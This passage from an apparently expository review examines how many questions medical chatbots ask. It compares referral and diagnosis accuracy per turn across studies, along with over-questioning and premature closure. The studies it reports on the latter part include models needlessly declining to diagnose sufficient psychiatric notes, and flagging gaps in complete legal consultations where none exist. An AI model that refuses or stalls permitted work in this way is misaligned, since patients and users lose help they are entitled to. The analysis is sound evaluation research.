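Patients may also stay but answer carelessly. Both walk-in clinic papers mention "survey fatigue", a known problem with long questionnaires. In the larger one, Li, Tauseef and colleagues rated whether each first answer was clear, detailed, informative and relevant, which allows a rough check. When patients were given a fixed list of 15 questions, an average of 75% of answers to the first five met all four standards, compared with 81% for the last five. When a language model asked the questions, the averages were 85% and 82%. These ratings show no clear decline over 15 questions, but only 13 people answered the fixed list, and the later questions may be easier. The model's worst result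 (50%) was on a late question, but that question asked about tobacco, alcohol and drugs at once.

Patients may mind long consultations less if they know how to control the length. People who helped design the chatbot P&P Care found it hard to manage how long a consultation lasted, so the developers made short videos about starting a conversation, ending it and managing time. They randomised participants to get the videos first or go straight to the chatbot. Those who got the videos had longer conversations (about 1,500 Chinese words against 1,200), but blinded raters scored their conversations higher for matching the length the participant expected (3.93 against 3.48 out of 5).

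### Delay when the problem is urgent

A few minutes' delay means little to someone with a sore throat but could be serious for someone having a heart attack. At PreA's pace, a patient answers a red-flag question about three minutes later if it is asked ninth instead of first. At the walk-in clinic's pace, asking it fifteenth instead of first would delay the answer by roughly nine to thirteen minutes.

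Most of this delay comes from the order of the questions and from holding back the answers until the end. The Emergency Severity Index, described earlier, avoids the first problem by putting the question about lifesaving care first. Sorin and Klang address the second with the example of a patient who reports a rash and then mentions breathlessness that began that morning. The system could report the breathlessness to the triage clinician at once, before asking more about the rash. They also recommend that patients be able to get urgent help without finishing the interview. With this design, an unnecessary question about the rash still wastes the patient's time but no longer delays urgent care.

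Sorin and Klang make an argument about design and don't measure the harm from delay. The AMIE study couldn't have measured it either, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care.

### What follow-up questions give back

The two walk-in clinic studies come closest to directly comparing fewer questions with more. Li, Gross and colleagues told 33 patients they would be talking to a chatbot. Sixteen of them talked to GPT-4, and the other 17 talked to a clinician who typed the replies. GPT-4 and the clinicians worked from the same script of 15 questions and were instructed to follow up on vague answers. The clinicians asked an average of 3.0 additional questions per patient, and GPT-4 asked 0.4.

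Patients' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. But in interviews, several people who had talked to the model said they had expected more follow-up questions, and some felt the conversation wasn't thorough. One had mentioned that their mother had several allergies and was surprised when the model didn't ask which ones. The shallow questions made the exercise seem pointless to patients new to this kind of interview.

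The larger study added the fixed questionnaire as a third condition. Across 16 patients each, the model asked 9 follow-up questions and the clinicians asked 48. The ages, sexes and education levels of the model's 16 patients are identical in the two papers, and those of the clinicians' patients are nearly identical. The studies almost certainly share most of their patients, so a reader shouldn't count them as two independent findings.

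Follow-up questions improved the answers. After any follow-ups, 79.7% of responses were satisfactory with the questionnaire, 88.2% with the model and 92.1% with the clinicians, though only the difference between the questionnaire and the clinicians was statistically significant. The clinicians' conversations were about two turns longer than the model's, or one and a half to two minutes at this clinic's pace. The extra time seems worthwhile for clearer answers in a history that a doctor will rely on.

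GPT-4 asked too little here. It followed up on 8 of 37 unsatisfactory first answers from patients, while the clinicians followed up on 22 of 41. It did not follow up on 19 of 20 unclear answers. But 26 of the clinicians' 48 follow-ups came after an answer that was already satisfactory. Some of these may have been over-questioning, and others may have pursued something important that a good answer had brought up. The ratings don't distinguish between the two because they measure the quality of an answer, not its effect on a decision. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may follow up more.

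Seeming thorough has a real benefit, because patients who think an interview was shallow may not trust the advice that follows. But a question can make an interview seem thorough without improving the decision. For example, knowing about the mother's allergies would hardly ever change which department a patient should visit. Instead of asking, a referral chatbot could explain that the doctor will ask about family history later.

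A chatbot can also save patients time by cutting text other than its questions. In the smaller study, 43% of the model's utterances were questions, compared with 53% of the clinicians'. The rest of the model's utterances were expressions of empathy and explanations, which patients still had to read.

### People leave things out

Two studies published in 2026 suggest that chatbots can't rely on patients to provide the necessary details unprompted. In one, published in *Nature Health*, Reis and colleagues asked 500 people to describe either an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a chatbot would read their description, and others believed a doctor would. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), descriptions for the chatbot averaged 228.7 characters, about 10% fewer than the 255.6 for the doctor. They were also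 less suitable for judging urgency, even when the writer actually had the symptoms.

The researchers recommend that chatbots ask for missing details and show patients an example of a good description. The example is less of a burden because it doesn't add a turn to the conversation. Participants only wrote descriptions, so the study doesn't show how much of the missing detail a follow-up question would recover. The study also doesn't justify asking everyone for more, since a short message may already contain enough for a coarse decision.

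In the other study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to choose one of five broad actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three chatbots or whatever sources they normally would. Those with a chatbot chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. When given the full scenarios directly, the same models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time.

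Part of the problem was missing information. Bean and colleagues reviewed 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that people tend to give information gradually rather than all at once. A chatbot that answers the first message straight away will often reach a conclusion too early, an error known as premature closure.

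More questions would fix only part of this. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, so they often failed to pick out or use a good suggestion. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. These results support asking a few questions about whatever is missing, then giving one clear recommendation.

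The models date from 2024 and the participants were acting out scenarios, so the exact percentages won't apply to current systems. One of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

### What simulated patients hide

Bean and colleagues also repeated their experiment with language models in place of the human participants. The simulated participants chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results on each scenario only weakly predicted how well real people would choose an action, and did not predict how well real people would name conditions.

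Simulated patients also behave differently from real ones during the conversation. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation*, compared real and simulated dialogues from 16 datasets. Patients in real online consultations volunteered facts in 32% of their turns, compared with 15% for simulated patients, and raised a new concern in 18%, compared with 8%.

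Using simulated patients could bias a count of questions in either direction. If a simulated patient reveals facts only when asked, a test will overstate how many questions a chatbot needs, because some real patients would have volunteered the answer. A test could also understate the number, because a real patient may change the subject without answering, and the chatbot then has to ask again. People in the Würzburg and UK studies left out details that a simulated patient would usually provide as soon as the chatbot asked.

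A longer chat gives a poor network connection more chances to fail, a problem that doesn't arise in simulations running on a server. P&P Care passed safety checks in all 1,200 of its simulated conversations, but when the developers then tried it in mountainous parts of Sichuan and Chongqing, only four of ten people completed a consultation because of poor connections. The developers later fixed the problem with measures such as offline storage.

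A simulation can include some impatience. The simulated conversations that Tao and colleagues used to refine PreA ended after ten unresolved rounds of questions. A more realistic version would give the patient a small chance of leaving at every turn, but builders would currently have to guess that chance, and their guess can determine which system looks better. Suppose one chatbot asks 20 questions and correctly refers 90% of the patients who finish, while another asks five and correctly refers 80%. If 1% of patients leave at each turn, the shorter chat sends more people to the right department, 76% against 74%. If only 0.1% leave at each turn, the longer chat does better, 88% against 80%.

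## Finding the turn at which more questions stop helping

At a penalty of 0.02 per question, one extra correct referral justifies up to 50 questions. At 0.01, the figure that waiting times in the PreA trial suggest, it justifies up to 100. A builder can compare these limits with the number of questions a chatbot needs for each extra correct decision.

### Forcing a decision after every turn

To measure this, a tester needs cases with known answers and a patient, usually simulated, for each one. The patient describes the problem, and the tester makes the model name its decision at once, as though the conversation had ended. That is turn 0. The model then asks a question, receives the answer and decides again, and this continues up to a limit. Plotting the proportion of correct decisions, *A*, against the number of turns gives a curve. Between an earlier turn *s* and a later turn *t*:

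extra questions per extra correct decision = (*t* − *s*) / (*A*ₜ − *A*ₛ)

If two more turns raise accuracy from 70% to 74%, 100 patients answer 200 more questions and four more of them get the right decision. That is 50 more questions for each additional right decision. This assumes one question per turn, although a single message can contain several.

How the tester asks for the decision can affect the result. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), models given the diagnostic question first and then the case piece by piece tended to answer early and scored worse. Most of the drop in score disappeared when the question came last. A model that has already named a department may likewise keep repeating it, so it is safer to ask for each decision in a separate copy of the conversation and keep the request and answer out of the original.

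An easier option is to record complete conversations and cut them short afterwards. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) kept only the first few turns and asked AMIE for a list of likely diagnoses. AMIE's accuracy began to level off within 10 turns, whether it or a primary care physician had asked the questions. This method may understate what a short conversation can achieve, because a doctor who knew there were only five turns might have asked the best questions first.

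### Five turns of outpatient referral

The outpatient referral benchmark suits this calculation. In *Large Language Models for Outpatient Referral*, another version of the paper with the sore throat dialogue, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) made the models choose a department at the start and after each of five turns. They used about 860 patient records, which two physicians had matched to a department at each of the two hospitals. These are some of the results for the hospital with 45 departments.

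| Model | Turn 0 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Questions per extra correct referral, turns 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 66.6% | 67.9% | 154 |
| GPT-5 | 65.8% | 67.2% | 73.1% | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 64.0% | 56.1% | Accuracy fell |
| Mixtral | 45.0% | 35.2% | 21.5% | Accuracy fell |

At PreA's pace of 23 seconds per turn, GPT-4o's patients would spend a combined total of almost an hour on the last two turns for each extra correct referral, compared with about 13 minutes for GPT-5's patients.

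GPT-5's last two turns seem worthwhile, but only after it has already asked three questions. Its first three turns gained just 1.4 points, so all five together took about 68 questions per extra correct referral. A builder should therefore choose a stopping point by taking the accuracy at each turn, subtracting the penalty for all the questions so far, and picking the turn with the highest result. At a penalty of 0.01 per question, the best stopping point is three turns for GPT-4o and five for GPT-5. At 0.02, both models would do best by referring patients straight from the opening message.

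This calculation treats every wrong referral as equally bad and gives every patient the same number of questions. A chatbot that questioned only the patients whose department was in doubt might do better at either penalty. A question about red flags can also be worth far more than its effect on average accuracy.

GPT-5's results show the risk of stopping the test too soon. Its accuracy dipped to 64.3% after the first question and was barely above its starting point by the third, then rose by four points at turn 4. A tester who allowed only three turns would have concluded that GPT-5's questions were almost useless.

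With the shorter list of 25 departments, GPT-4o started about ten points higher, at 72.8%, and finished at 77.0%. The higher start fits the idea that a coarser decision needs less detail. But questions can still help with a coarse decision. GPT-5 gained ten points over five turns on the shorter list, from 71.7% to 81.6%, compared with seven on the longer one.

Mixtral's accuracy more than halved on both lists. Some drops like this may have little to do with medical mistakes, because the department name had to match the list exactly. Yi-1.5-Chat fell from 51.5% to 8.3% after a single question. One patient reply is unlikely to mislead a model that much, so it may have stopped giving a usable department name. Testers should count unusable answers separately from wrong ones because they need different fixes.

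GPT-4o's late gain of 1.3 points is about 11 patients. If turns 3 and 5 were separate samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 4.4 points in either direction. GPT-4o's last two turns could therefore have taken as few as 35 questions per extra correct referral, or they could have produced no extra correct referrals at all. GPT-5's late gain of 5.9 points is larger than chance would readily explain.

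The same patients appear at every turn, so the margin is probably narrower. A tester can calculate it by counting the referrals that changed from wrong to right and those that changed from right to wrong. A net gain of 11 patients is fairly convincing if 15 referrals improved and 4 got worse, but not if 60 improved and 49 got worse.

Liu and colleagues also asked six people to question the simulated patients in 30 of the cases, with as many follow-up questions as they needed. Two chief physicians averaged 82.1%, two senior nurses 69.1% and two people without medical training 37.1%. GPT-5 after five turns falls between the nurses and the physicians, although averages from so few people and cases could easily be off by ten points. The nurses' score is at least plausible, since an earlier study the researchers cite found referral error rates of 22% to 34% at Chinese guidance desks. The more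 accurate physician took 6.2 turns on average, more than any of the models had, so these results don't suggest that experts do better by asking fewer questions.

### Limits of the referral curve

The experiment required every model to ask questions for five turns, and the prompt told the questioning model to "continuously ask key questions related to department recommendations". The curves therefore show how much extra questions helped, but not whether any of these models would have kept asking if allowed to stop.

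The printed prompt for the questioning model contains no list of departments, although the separate prompt that requests the referral does. Without that list, the questioning model has no information that the hospital separates fillings from extractions, so it has little basis for asking which one the patient needs. Giving it the list might make the same five turns more productive.

The choice of cases probably makes questions look less useful than they would be in a hospital. The researchers started with 2,000 records, required a clear and specific main complaint, and discarded every record on which the two physicians disagreed. These filters make the scoring more reliable, but they remove patients with vague or ambiguous problems, who may benefit most from another question.

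Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare departments, because a few busy ones account for a large share of the cases. In a related task, where models read finished dialogues, GPT-4o chose the right department 74% of the time but scored 44% on a measure that gives every department equal weight. Accuracy could therefore still be rising for patients who need a rare department even when the overall curve is flat.

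The results also depend on the simulated patient. Liu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a DeepSeek model playing the patient instead of GPT-4o. The published results for the two hospitals appear to be swapped, since most models do better on the longer list. Whether or not they are, GPT-4o gained less than half a point over its last two turns. Its accuracy before asking anything was at least 68.8%, higher than it reached on the longer list after five turns with the original patient. Changing the patient's opening message therefore raised GPT-4o's accuracy more than five rounds of questions did.

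Tracking the model's uncertainty is not a reliable substitute for the scoring, because a fall in entropy, the measure of spread introduced earlier, doesn't guarantee a rise in accuracy. Liu and colleagues had the models rate every department against seven kinds of evidence at each turn, and converted the ratings into probabilities. Over five turns on the longer list, Mixtral's probabilities narrowed from the equivalent of 41 equally likely departments to 16, while its accuracy fell.

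AMIE's conversations with real patients in Boston support the same conclusion. Brodeur and colleagues found that more information improved the diagnosis only in conversations that ended successfully, yet AMIE's stated uncertainty did not differ significantly between those conversations and the rest. Some of the difference in diagnostic improvement is inevitable because the researchers sorted the conversations by how they ended. The result on uncertainty is still a problem for any system that uses its own confidence to decide when to stop asking questions.

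### Ten questions or twenty

Extra questions can also stop helping in diagnosis, which normally needs more detail than referral. In *Improving Interactive Diagnostic Ability of a Large Language Model Agent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models question simulated patients and rank the most likely diseases, after 10 questions in one comparison and after 20 in another. The patients were based on records from a Chinese hospital and an American intensive care unit, with 2,500 cases from each.

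No model improved significantly with 20 questions instead of 10, and many got worse. In the Chinese cases, the best system ranked the right disease first 50% of the time after 10 questions and 51% after 20. It ranked the right disease in its top five 81% and 84% of the time. If these gains are real, it took 1,000 extra questions to get one more correct first choice and about 333 to get the right disease into the top five in one more case. Results for the American cases rose by one to two points.

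Sun and colleagues treat 10 as an appropriate number of questions and use it for the rest of their experiments. But with only two points on the curve, the gains could have levelled off at 6 or at 15. The limit also applies only to these models and to a first diagnosis based mainly on the patient's history, so it shouldn't become a general quota.

The best system was Qwen 2.5, a general language model, with two added components trained on hospital records. One chose questions about the current illness and the other made the diagnosis. After 10 questions, this system put the right disease first in about 50% of the Chinese cases, compared with 34% for Qwen 2.5 alone. That gain of about 16 points was much larger than any the models made from 10 more questions. Yet the improved system's conversations recovered only slightly more of the recorded history of the illness, 67% compared with 60%. Much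 of the improvement therefore probably came from interpreting the answers better.

### When a flat curve means the model isn't using the answers

The main risk in reading these curves is mistaking why accuracy stays flat. The answers may contain nothing useful, or the model may fail to use them. In the first case the builder should cut the questions, but in the second, cutting them would hide the fault without improving the decisions.

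*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from emergency triage. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked for an Emergency Severity Index level at five points. The first came after four utterances, which covered the main complaint, and the others came a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way through the rest of the conversation. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from patient records, and emergency clinicians wrote 50.

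The researchers scored the models' agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and larger errors lower the score more. With the complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower at every point in the conversations, and giving them more of a conversation didn't significantly improve their scores. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor voting among several answers removed the plateau.

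Srirag and colleagues then edited the conversations. Deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint changed the scores at every later point, but moving it to the end brought the final scores back to normal. Deleting stretches from the middle made almost no difference. A builder might conclude from these results alone that everything after the main complaint was over-questioning.

Three emergency clinicians judged 50 of the same conversations and, like the models, could choose when to commit to a level. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. The conversations may have contained clearer clues than real patients give, because language models wrote them from cases with a known level. But the tested models had the same clues and did far worse.

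The models could also find the relevant facts when asked. Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 red flags per generated conversation for the most urgent patients, compared with 1.8 for the least urgent. The models had trouble turning such facts into a triage level. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the typical probability of the correct level fell by a factor of two to six over the conversation. Asking these models to stop earlier would save patients some time, but a safe triage system would need to make better use of the answers.

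A tester can separate the two explanations by giving the same transcript to clinicians or to a different model. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) used a simple statistical classifier that predicted urgency from the facts the patient had disclosed so far. Because the classifier stayed the same, any change in its predictions had to come from the new facts. In dialogues generated from 4,041 emergency visits, its accuracy rose as the facts accumulated and reached 59% by round 10, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common urgency level. The patients' answers therefore carried information about urgency, whether or not a particular language model used it.

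Zhu and colleagues also had 11 language models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, act as the triage clinician for up to ten rounds with the same simulated patient. All of them had drawn out about 19% of the available facts after two rounds and 53% after six, but only 58% to 68% by round 10. Each round added about 8.5 points between rounds 2 and 6, and 1.3 to 3.5 points after that. In the 4,041 ready-made dialogues, the facts most important for triage tended to come out early. By round 10 the patients had disclosed 86% of those facts, compared with 66% of all facts. This suggests that a triage model can stop well before it has a complete history.

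Most of the models' questions concerned the main complaint, the nature of the symptoms, and pain. Roughly 12% to 22% of questions, depending on the model, were about symptom details. This share doesn't measure over-questioning, because learning when a pain started or whether it is getting worse can change how urgently someone needs care. Zhu and colleagues warn that scoring models on the facts they collect can favour those that ask more questions, which is one reason the study capped the number of rounds.

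### Counting repeated and unhelpful questions

A curve shows when questions stop helping on average, but not which questions to remove. Repeated questions are the easiest to identify. The *TeleMedBench* rule against them doesn't normally count two similar questions in the same message. It also allows a repeated question if the doctor model gives a reason for asking again. This exception makes sense for medicines and allergies, where checking twice can be good practice. But the scoring instructions accept reasons as general as "for safety's sake", so a model could use one to justify every repetition.

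Current models rarely break this rule. Depending on the model, between 87% and 98% of consultations contained no redundant questions. GPT-6 Astra, at its high reasoning setting, asked an average of 13.5 questions per case and avoided redundancy in 98% of consultations. Claude Opus 5, at its maximum setting, asked an average of 24.2 and avoided it in 94%. The redundancy score therefore barely reflects how many questions a model asks. If the longer consultations contain over-questioning, most of it must be new questions.

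*DIPSY* (2026), a test of psychiatric interviews, has a slightly broader rule. It gives no credit for a question about something the interview has already confirmed or ruled out, so it can catch a new question whose answer follows from earlier answers. It reports the total number of turns separately.

Other measures try to count every unhelpful question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond MedQA*, a survey of medical tests for language models, describe a formula in which a second model reviews each step of the first model's reasoning:

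efficiency = (number of useful steps) / (total number of steps)

A useful step adds an insight, contributes to the final decision and doesn't repeat an earlier step. The same formula would give a consultation a score of 0.6 if six of its ten questions were useful. According to the survey, nobody had yet designed an efficiency measure specifically for multi-turn consultations.

If the formula were used for referral, the reviewing model might wrongly credit the earlier question about losing one's voice, which helps with the diagnosis but not the referral. It might also mark down a question about worsening chest pain because the patient said no and the decision stayed the same, even though a yes could have changed the referral. The model should therefore score each question without seeing the reply, based on whether any plausible answer would have led to a different department.

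Evaluations should also report accuracy alongside efficiency scores and turn counts, because a low turn count can mean either efficient questioning or stopping too early. On 60 difficult cases in *MedRoundsQA*, the model that asked least stopped early, after five turns, and got 25% right. Resident physicians were efficient. They used 40% fewer turns than the models did on average and got 48% right, compared with the models' 27%.

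One solution is to compare systems that have similar accuracy and prefer the one with fewer turns, as *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) recommends for diagnosis. It also counts any conversation longer than 50 turns as a failure. Another solution is to compare accuracy at a similar number of turns. *GraphMed-LT* (2025) tests a method for organising what a patient has already said. The method was right 73.0% of the time with an average of 7.7 questions, while a rival was right 67.5% of the time with 7.8. It was more accurate without asking more questions, so a builder should look for improvements like this before adding turns.

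In TeleMedBench, models that asked more questions generally made better clinical decisions, but they also made more factual medical errors. Qwen3.8-Max asked 23.1 questions per case and passed the test of clinical decisions in 41.6% of cases, compared with 30.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It also made at least one misleading or potentially harmful statement in 8.8% of consultations, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers note that its replies were more than twice as long, which gave it more chances to make a mistake, so the questions may not have caused the additional errors.

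Asking more questions seems to help much less with coarse decisions, such as referral, than with diagnosis. Grok 4.3 averaged 7.6 questions per case and gave an acceptable diagnosis in 50% of cases, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 24.2 and gave one in 79%. Their scores were almost the same, 83% and 85%, on whether the patient needed a referral, where to and how soon. However, the scoring allows small differences in urgency, and the models differ in much more than how many questions they ask. A fairer test would have the same model give a diagnosis and a referral decision after every turn, then compare where accuracy levels off for each.

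## Telling over-questioning from deciding too soon

Many of the experiments in the last section fixed the number of questions in advance. To find out whether a model tends to ask too many questions or decide too soon, a tester has to let it choose when to stop.

The test uses sufficient cases, in which the patient has already said enough for the decision, and insufficient cases, in which missing information could change the decision. Asking in a sufficient case is over-questioning, and deciding in an insufficient case is premature closure. The tester should report the two error rates separately because overall accuracy doesn't show which error a model makes. With equal numbers of each kind of case, a model that always asks and a model that never asks both score 50%.

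Choosing a department usually takes less detail than making a diagnosis, so a tester can't use labels from a test of chatbot diagnosis to judge a referral chatbot.

### Weighing one error against the other

Suppose a tester gives two models 100 sufficient cases and 100 insufficient ones.

| Model | Asks needlessly | Decides too soon | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 35 |

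Model B makes fewer errors overall than model A. It asks 30 fewer needless questions but makes 20 more premature decisions, so it is better only if a premature decision is less than 1.5 times as bad as a needless question.

That is unlikely in medicine. In the earlier example, leaving out the question about breathlessness gave up a net gain of 0.15, while a needless question lost 0.02. A premature decision was therefore as bad as 7.5 needless questions. With those values, model A's errors add up to a loss of 1.55 and model B's to 3.95, so A is clearly better despite making more errors.

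The comparison also depends on how common insufficient cases are. If a share *p* of patients have left out something that matters, B is better only if a premature decision is less bad than 1.5 × (1 − *p*)/*p* needless questions. This limit is 1.5 when the groups are equal in size and 13.5 when only one patient in ten has left something out. If a premature decision is as bad as 7.5 needless questions, B is better only when fewer than one patient in six has left something out. A tester who uses equal groups should reweight the results to match the patients the chatbot will see.

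Some premature decisions are much worse than others. In the earlier example, leaving out the perfect red-flag question lost 0.48, equivalent to 24 needless questions, so it makes sense to count missed red flags separately. Needless questioning also varies in severity, but one extra question and fifteen both count as one error. The tester should therefore also record how many questions the model asks after it has enough information.

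### Evidence of over-questioning

The clearest two-sided evidence of over-questioning comes from law. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned 432 Chinese civil judgments into pairs of consultations between a client and a lawyer. One consultation in each pair contains the facts of the case, and the other leaves out facts on which the dispute depends. Both have the same number of turns, so a model can't tell them apart by counting turns. The prompt told models to predict the court's verdict if the facts allowed it, and otherwise to ask about one missing point.

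Nine of the ten models did worse on the complete consultations than on the incomplete ones. Claude Opus 5, the best overall, treated 38.7% of complete consultations as incomplete and 16.4% of incomplete ones as complete. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 39.1% and 19.0%. The exception was LawLLM-7B, a small legal model, which failed to recognise 67.8% of the incomplete consultations.

These percentages probably won't carry over to medicine. Even with all the facts, the best model scored only 0.65 at predicting verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some models may have asked for more facts because they couldn't predict the ruling, even though no further fact would have helped. Choosing a department for a sore throat should involve less of this doubt. The prompt also encouraged asking, because Zhang and colleagues consider a premature legal judgment the more harmful error.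 Still, a model told to look for gaps may report them where there are none, and this could easily happen with medical histories too.

The same study suggests that badly chosen questions can make a decision worse as well as waste the user's time. In one experiment, the researchers gave three models incomplete consultations, each extended by three rounds of questions. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 0.43 to 0.56 when the questions recovered the missing facts, but fell to 0.39 when they recovered nothing important. The other two models' scores also fell by about 0.05 with the unhelpful questions. The researchers built the unhelpful dialogues to miss the important facts, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model already has enough information and asks one more question.

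*DIPSY*, the test of psychiatric interviews mentioned earlier, provides a medical example. At every turn, the doctor model lists the disorders it is considering, and it can stop whenever it is ready, up to a limit of 20 turns. In one interview, GPT-5.4 questioned a simulated patient with generalised anxiety disorder. From turn 5 onwards, its list matched the reference list, which a program works out from what the patient has revealed so far, but GPT-5.4 used all 20 turns before giving the correct diagnosis. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly diagnosed a patient with the same disorder in seven turns.

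Some of those last 15 turns were probably over-questioning, but the matching lists don't prove it. The reference list can contain several disorders, and the program always adds the true one, even if the patient's answers don't yet indicate it. GPT-5.4 could therefore match the list at turn 5 without having enough information to choose among the disorders on it. The questions in the last few turns scored zero for usefulness, which is stronger evidence of over-questioning. But the score covers only symptoms, so a question about how long the anxiety had lasted could score zero even though the diagnosis depends on the answer. Requiring a single diagnosis at turn 5 would have been a better test.

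The averages are consistent with this one interview. GPT-5.4 took 15.1 turns per patient and was right 73.9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 took 8.4 turns and was right 75.9% of the time. GPT-5.4's longer interviews gathered slightly more of the evidence that the diagnosis required (73% against 69%) but didn't lead to more correct diagnoses. Its average fell to 10.6 turns when a different language model played the patient and scored the interview, so the amount of apparent over-questioning depends partly on the simulation.

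### Evidence of premature closure

Most of the medical evidence points to the opposite error, deciding too soon. Handler and colleagues used 861 conversations from HealthBench, a public collection in which physicians had tagged whether the user had given enough context. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the next reply in each conversation. When the problem seemed low-risk but the user had left out important context, the models answered without seeking clarification 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73.2% for GPT-5.4 to 96.1% for DeepSeek R1. When the context was sufficient, they asked for clarification or told the user to seek more urgent care only 3.5% of the time.

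The models did better when a problem with missing context might be urgent, making the error in 19% of cases on average. In these cases, though, the researchers checked whether the model had told the user to get appropriate care, not whether it had asked a question. This is a sensible standard for emergencies, but it means the drop from 81% to 19% partly reflects a different test. The models may also be better at detecting danger than missing information, which is how Handler and colleagues interpret the drop.

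*Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama et al., 2026) reports a similar result with 1,048 real notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made it possible. A third settled disagreements about sufficiency. In one experiment, the models were given the whole note and could either diagnose the patient or decline. GPT-5.4 gave a diagnosis for 70.1% of the notes judged insufficient and declined for 14.5% of the sufficient ones. Mistral-3.1-24B, a smaller open model, was far more cautious, giving a diagnosis for 24.0% of the insufficient notes but declining for 58.3% of the sufficient ones.

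Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so Mistral's caution led to many needless refusals. Out of 1,000 notes with the same mix, GPT-5.4 would diagnose about 63 patients too soon and needlessly decline to diagnose 132, compared with 22 and 531 for Mistral. Mistral is the better choice only if one premature diagnosis is worse than about ten needless refusals. If half the notes were insufficient, a premature diagnosis would only need to be about as bad as a needless refusal for Mistral to be the better choice.

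Presacan and colleagues also revealed the notes one section at a time, giving a model the next section if it asked for more information, because a model can decline to diagnose without asking a question. When the prompt just requested a diagnosis, most diagnoses came before the point that the psychiatrists had marked as sufficient. Where the first section was not enough, GPT-5.4 asked for more in only about a quarter of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. Premature diagnoses were also less accurate than those made at the marked point. The psychiatrists had read the whole note before marking that point, and hindsight may have led them to place it too early. If so, the true rate of premature diagnosis is higher.

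A chatbot can decide too soon by carrying out a practical request before it has enough information about the patient's symptoms. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the same 1,200 simulated patients. The models acted as health assistants that could book appointments, request repeat prescriptions and put patients in a queue for a video call. The weakest models passed on triage in 32% of conversations and the strongest in 88%, and the assistants often carried out administrative requests without first checking the patient's symptoms. If a patient asks for an appointment next Tuesday, for example, the assistant can book it but may not have enough information to judge whether the patient can safely wait that long.

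Not all the triage failures come from deciding too soon, since a model can ask the right questions and still misjudge the answers. Vatanparvar and colleagues deliberately made two-thirds of the cases complicated, with several conditions or medicines, so the failure rates may be higher than they would be for ordinary patients. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is more informative than the rates themselves, because all the models had the same cases.

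A long conversation doesn't rule out premature closure. In another *DIPSY* interview, the patient had bipolar II disorder, but by turn 7 Qwen3 235B's only candidate diagnosis was major depression. At turn 9, the patient described taking on extra work and messaging people with ideas, which suggested a period of abnormally high mood. The model still kept depression as its only candidate and asked more questions that confirmed it. By the end, it had collected all the evidence required to diagnose depression, but the diagnosis was wrong. A tester who looked only at the interview's length might have blamed over-questioning, when the problem was that the model asked about the wrong things.

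### Why the results disagree

GPT-5.4 appears in all of the studies above except the test of health assistants, and it errs in different directions. It was too ready to answer low-risk health questions and to diagnose from psychiatric notes, yet it used more turns than most of the other models in the simulated psychiatric interviews. Over-questioning and premature closure therefore depend on how the test is set up as well as on the model.

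The prompt is probably the most important difference. Handler and colleagues' basic prompt told models to give "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which encourages an answer. Zhang and colleagues' legal prompt told models to check the facts for gaps, which encourages a question. Before introducing it, they gave three models consultations that students had written with important details missing. In one, a farmer wants to sue a neighbour for taking 500 bundles of cornstalks but doesn't say what the two agreed in writing after an earlier dispute. Kimi-K2.5 replied that the farmer could "absolutely" sue for the loss. GPT-5.4 explicitly stated that information was missing in 7.3% of these consultations, and the other two did so less often.

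The comparison isn't perfect, because the models and consultations differed from those in the main experiment. The psychiatric notes provide a cleaner comparison, because Presacan and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the models and notes the same. They found that telling models to ask or decline when unsure led to fewer premature diagnoses but more missed ones.

The test format also matters. In the HealthBench experiment, the model writes a single reply and never receives the user's answer, so asking a question gets it no information. In *DIPSY*, the model first updates its list of disorders and indicates whether it is ready to stop. If it isn't, a separate prompt requires it to ask a question. Asking is therefore a routine part of each turn, and the model is also given the number of turns left.

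The table below gives the rates of over-questioning and of deciding too soon from the three studies that report both. The last column shows how much more often a model asks or declines when information is missing than when nothing is missing. A model that asks or declines at random would score zero.

| Study | Model | Decides too soon | Asks or declines needlessly | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
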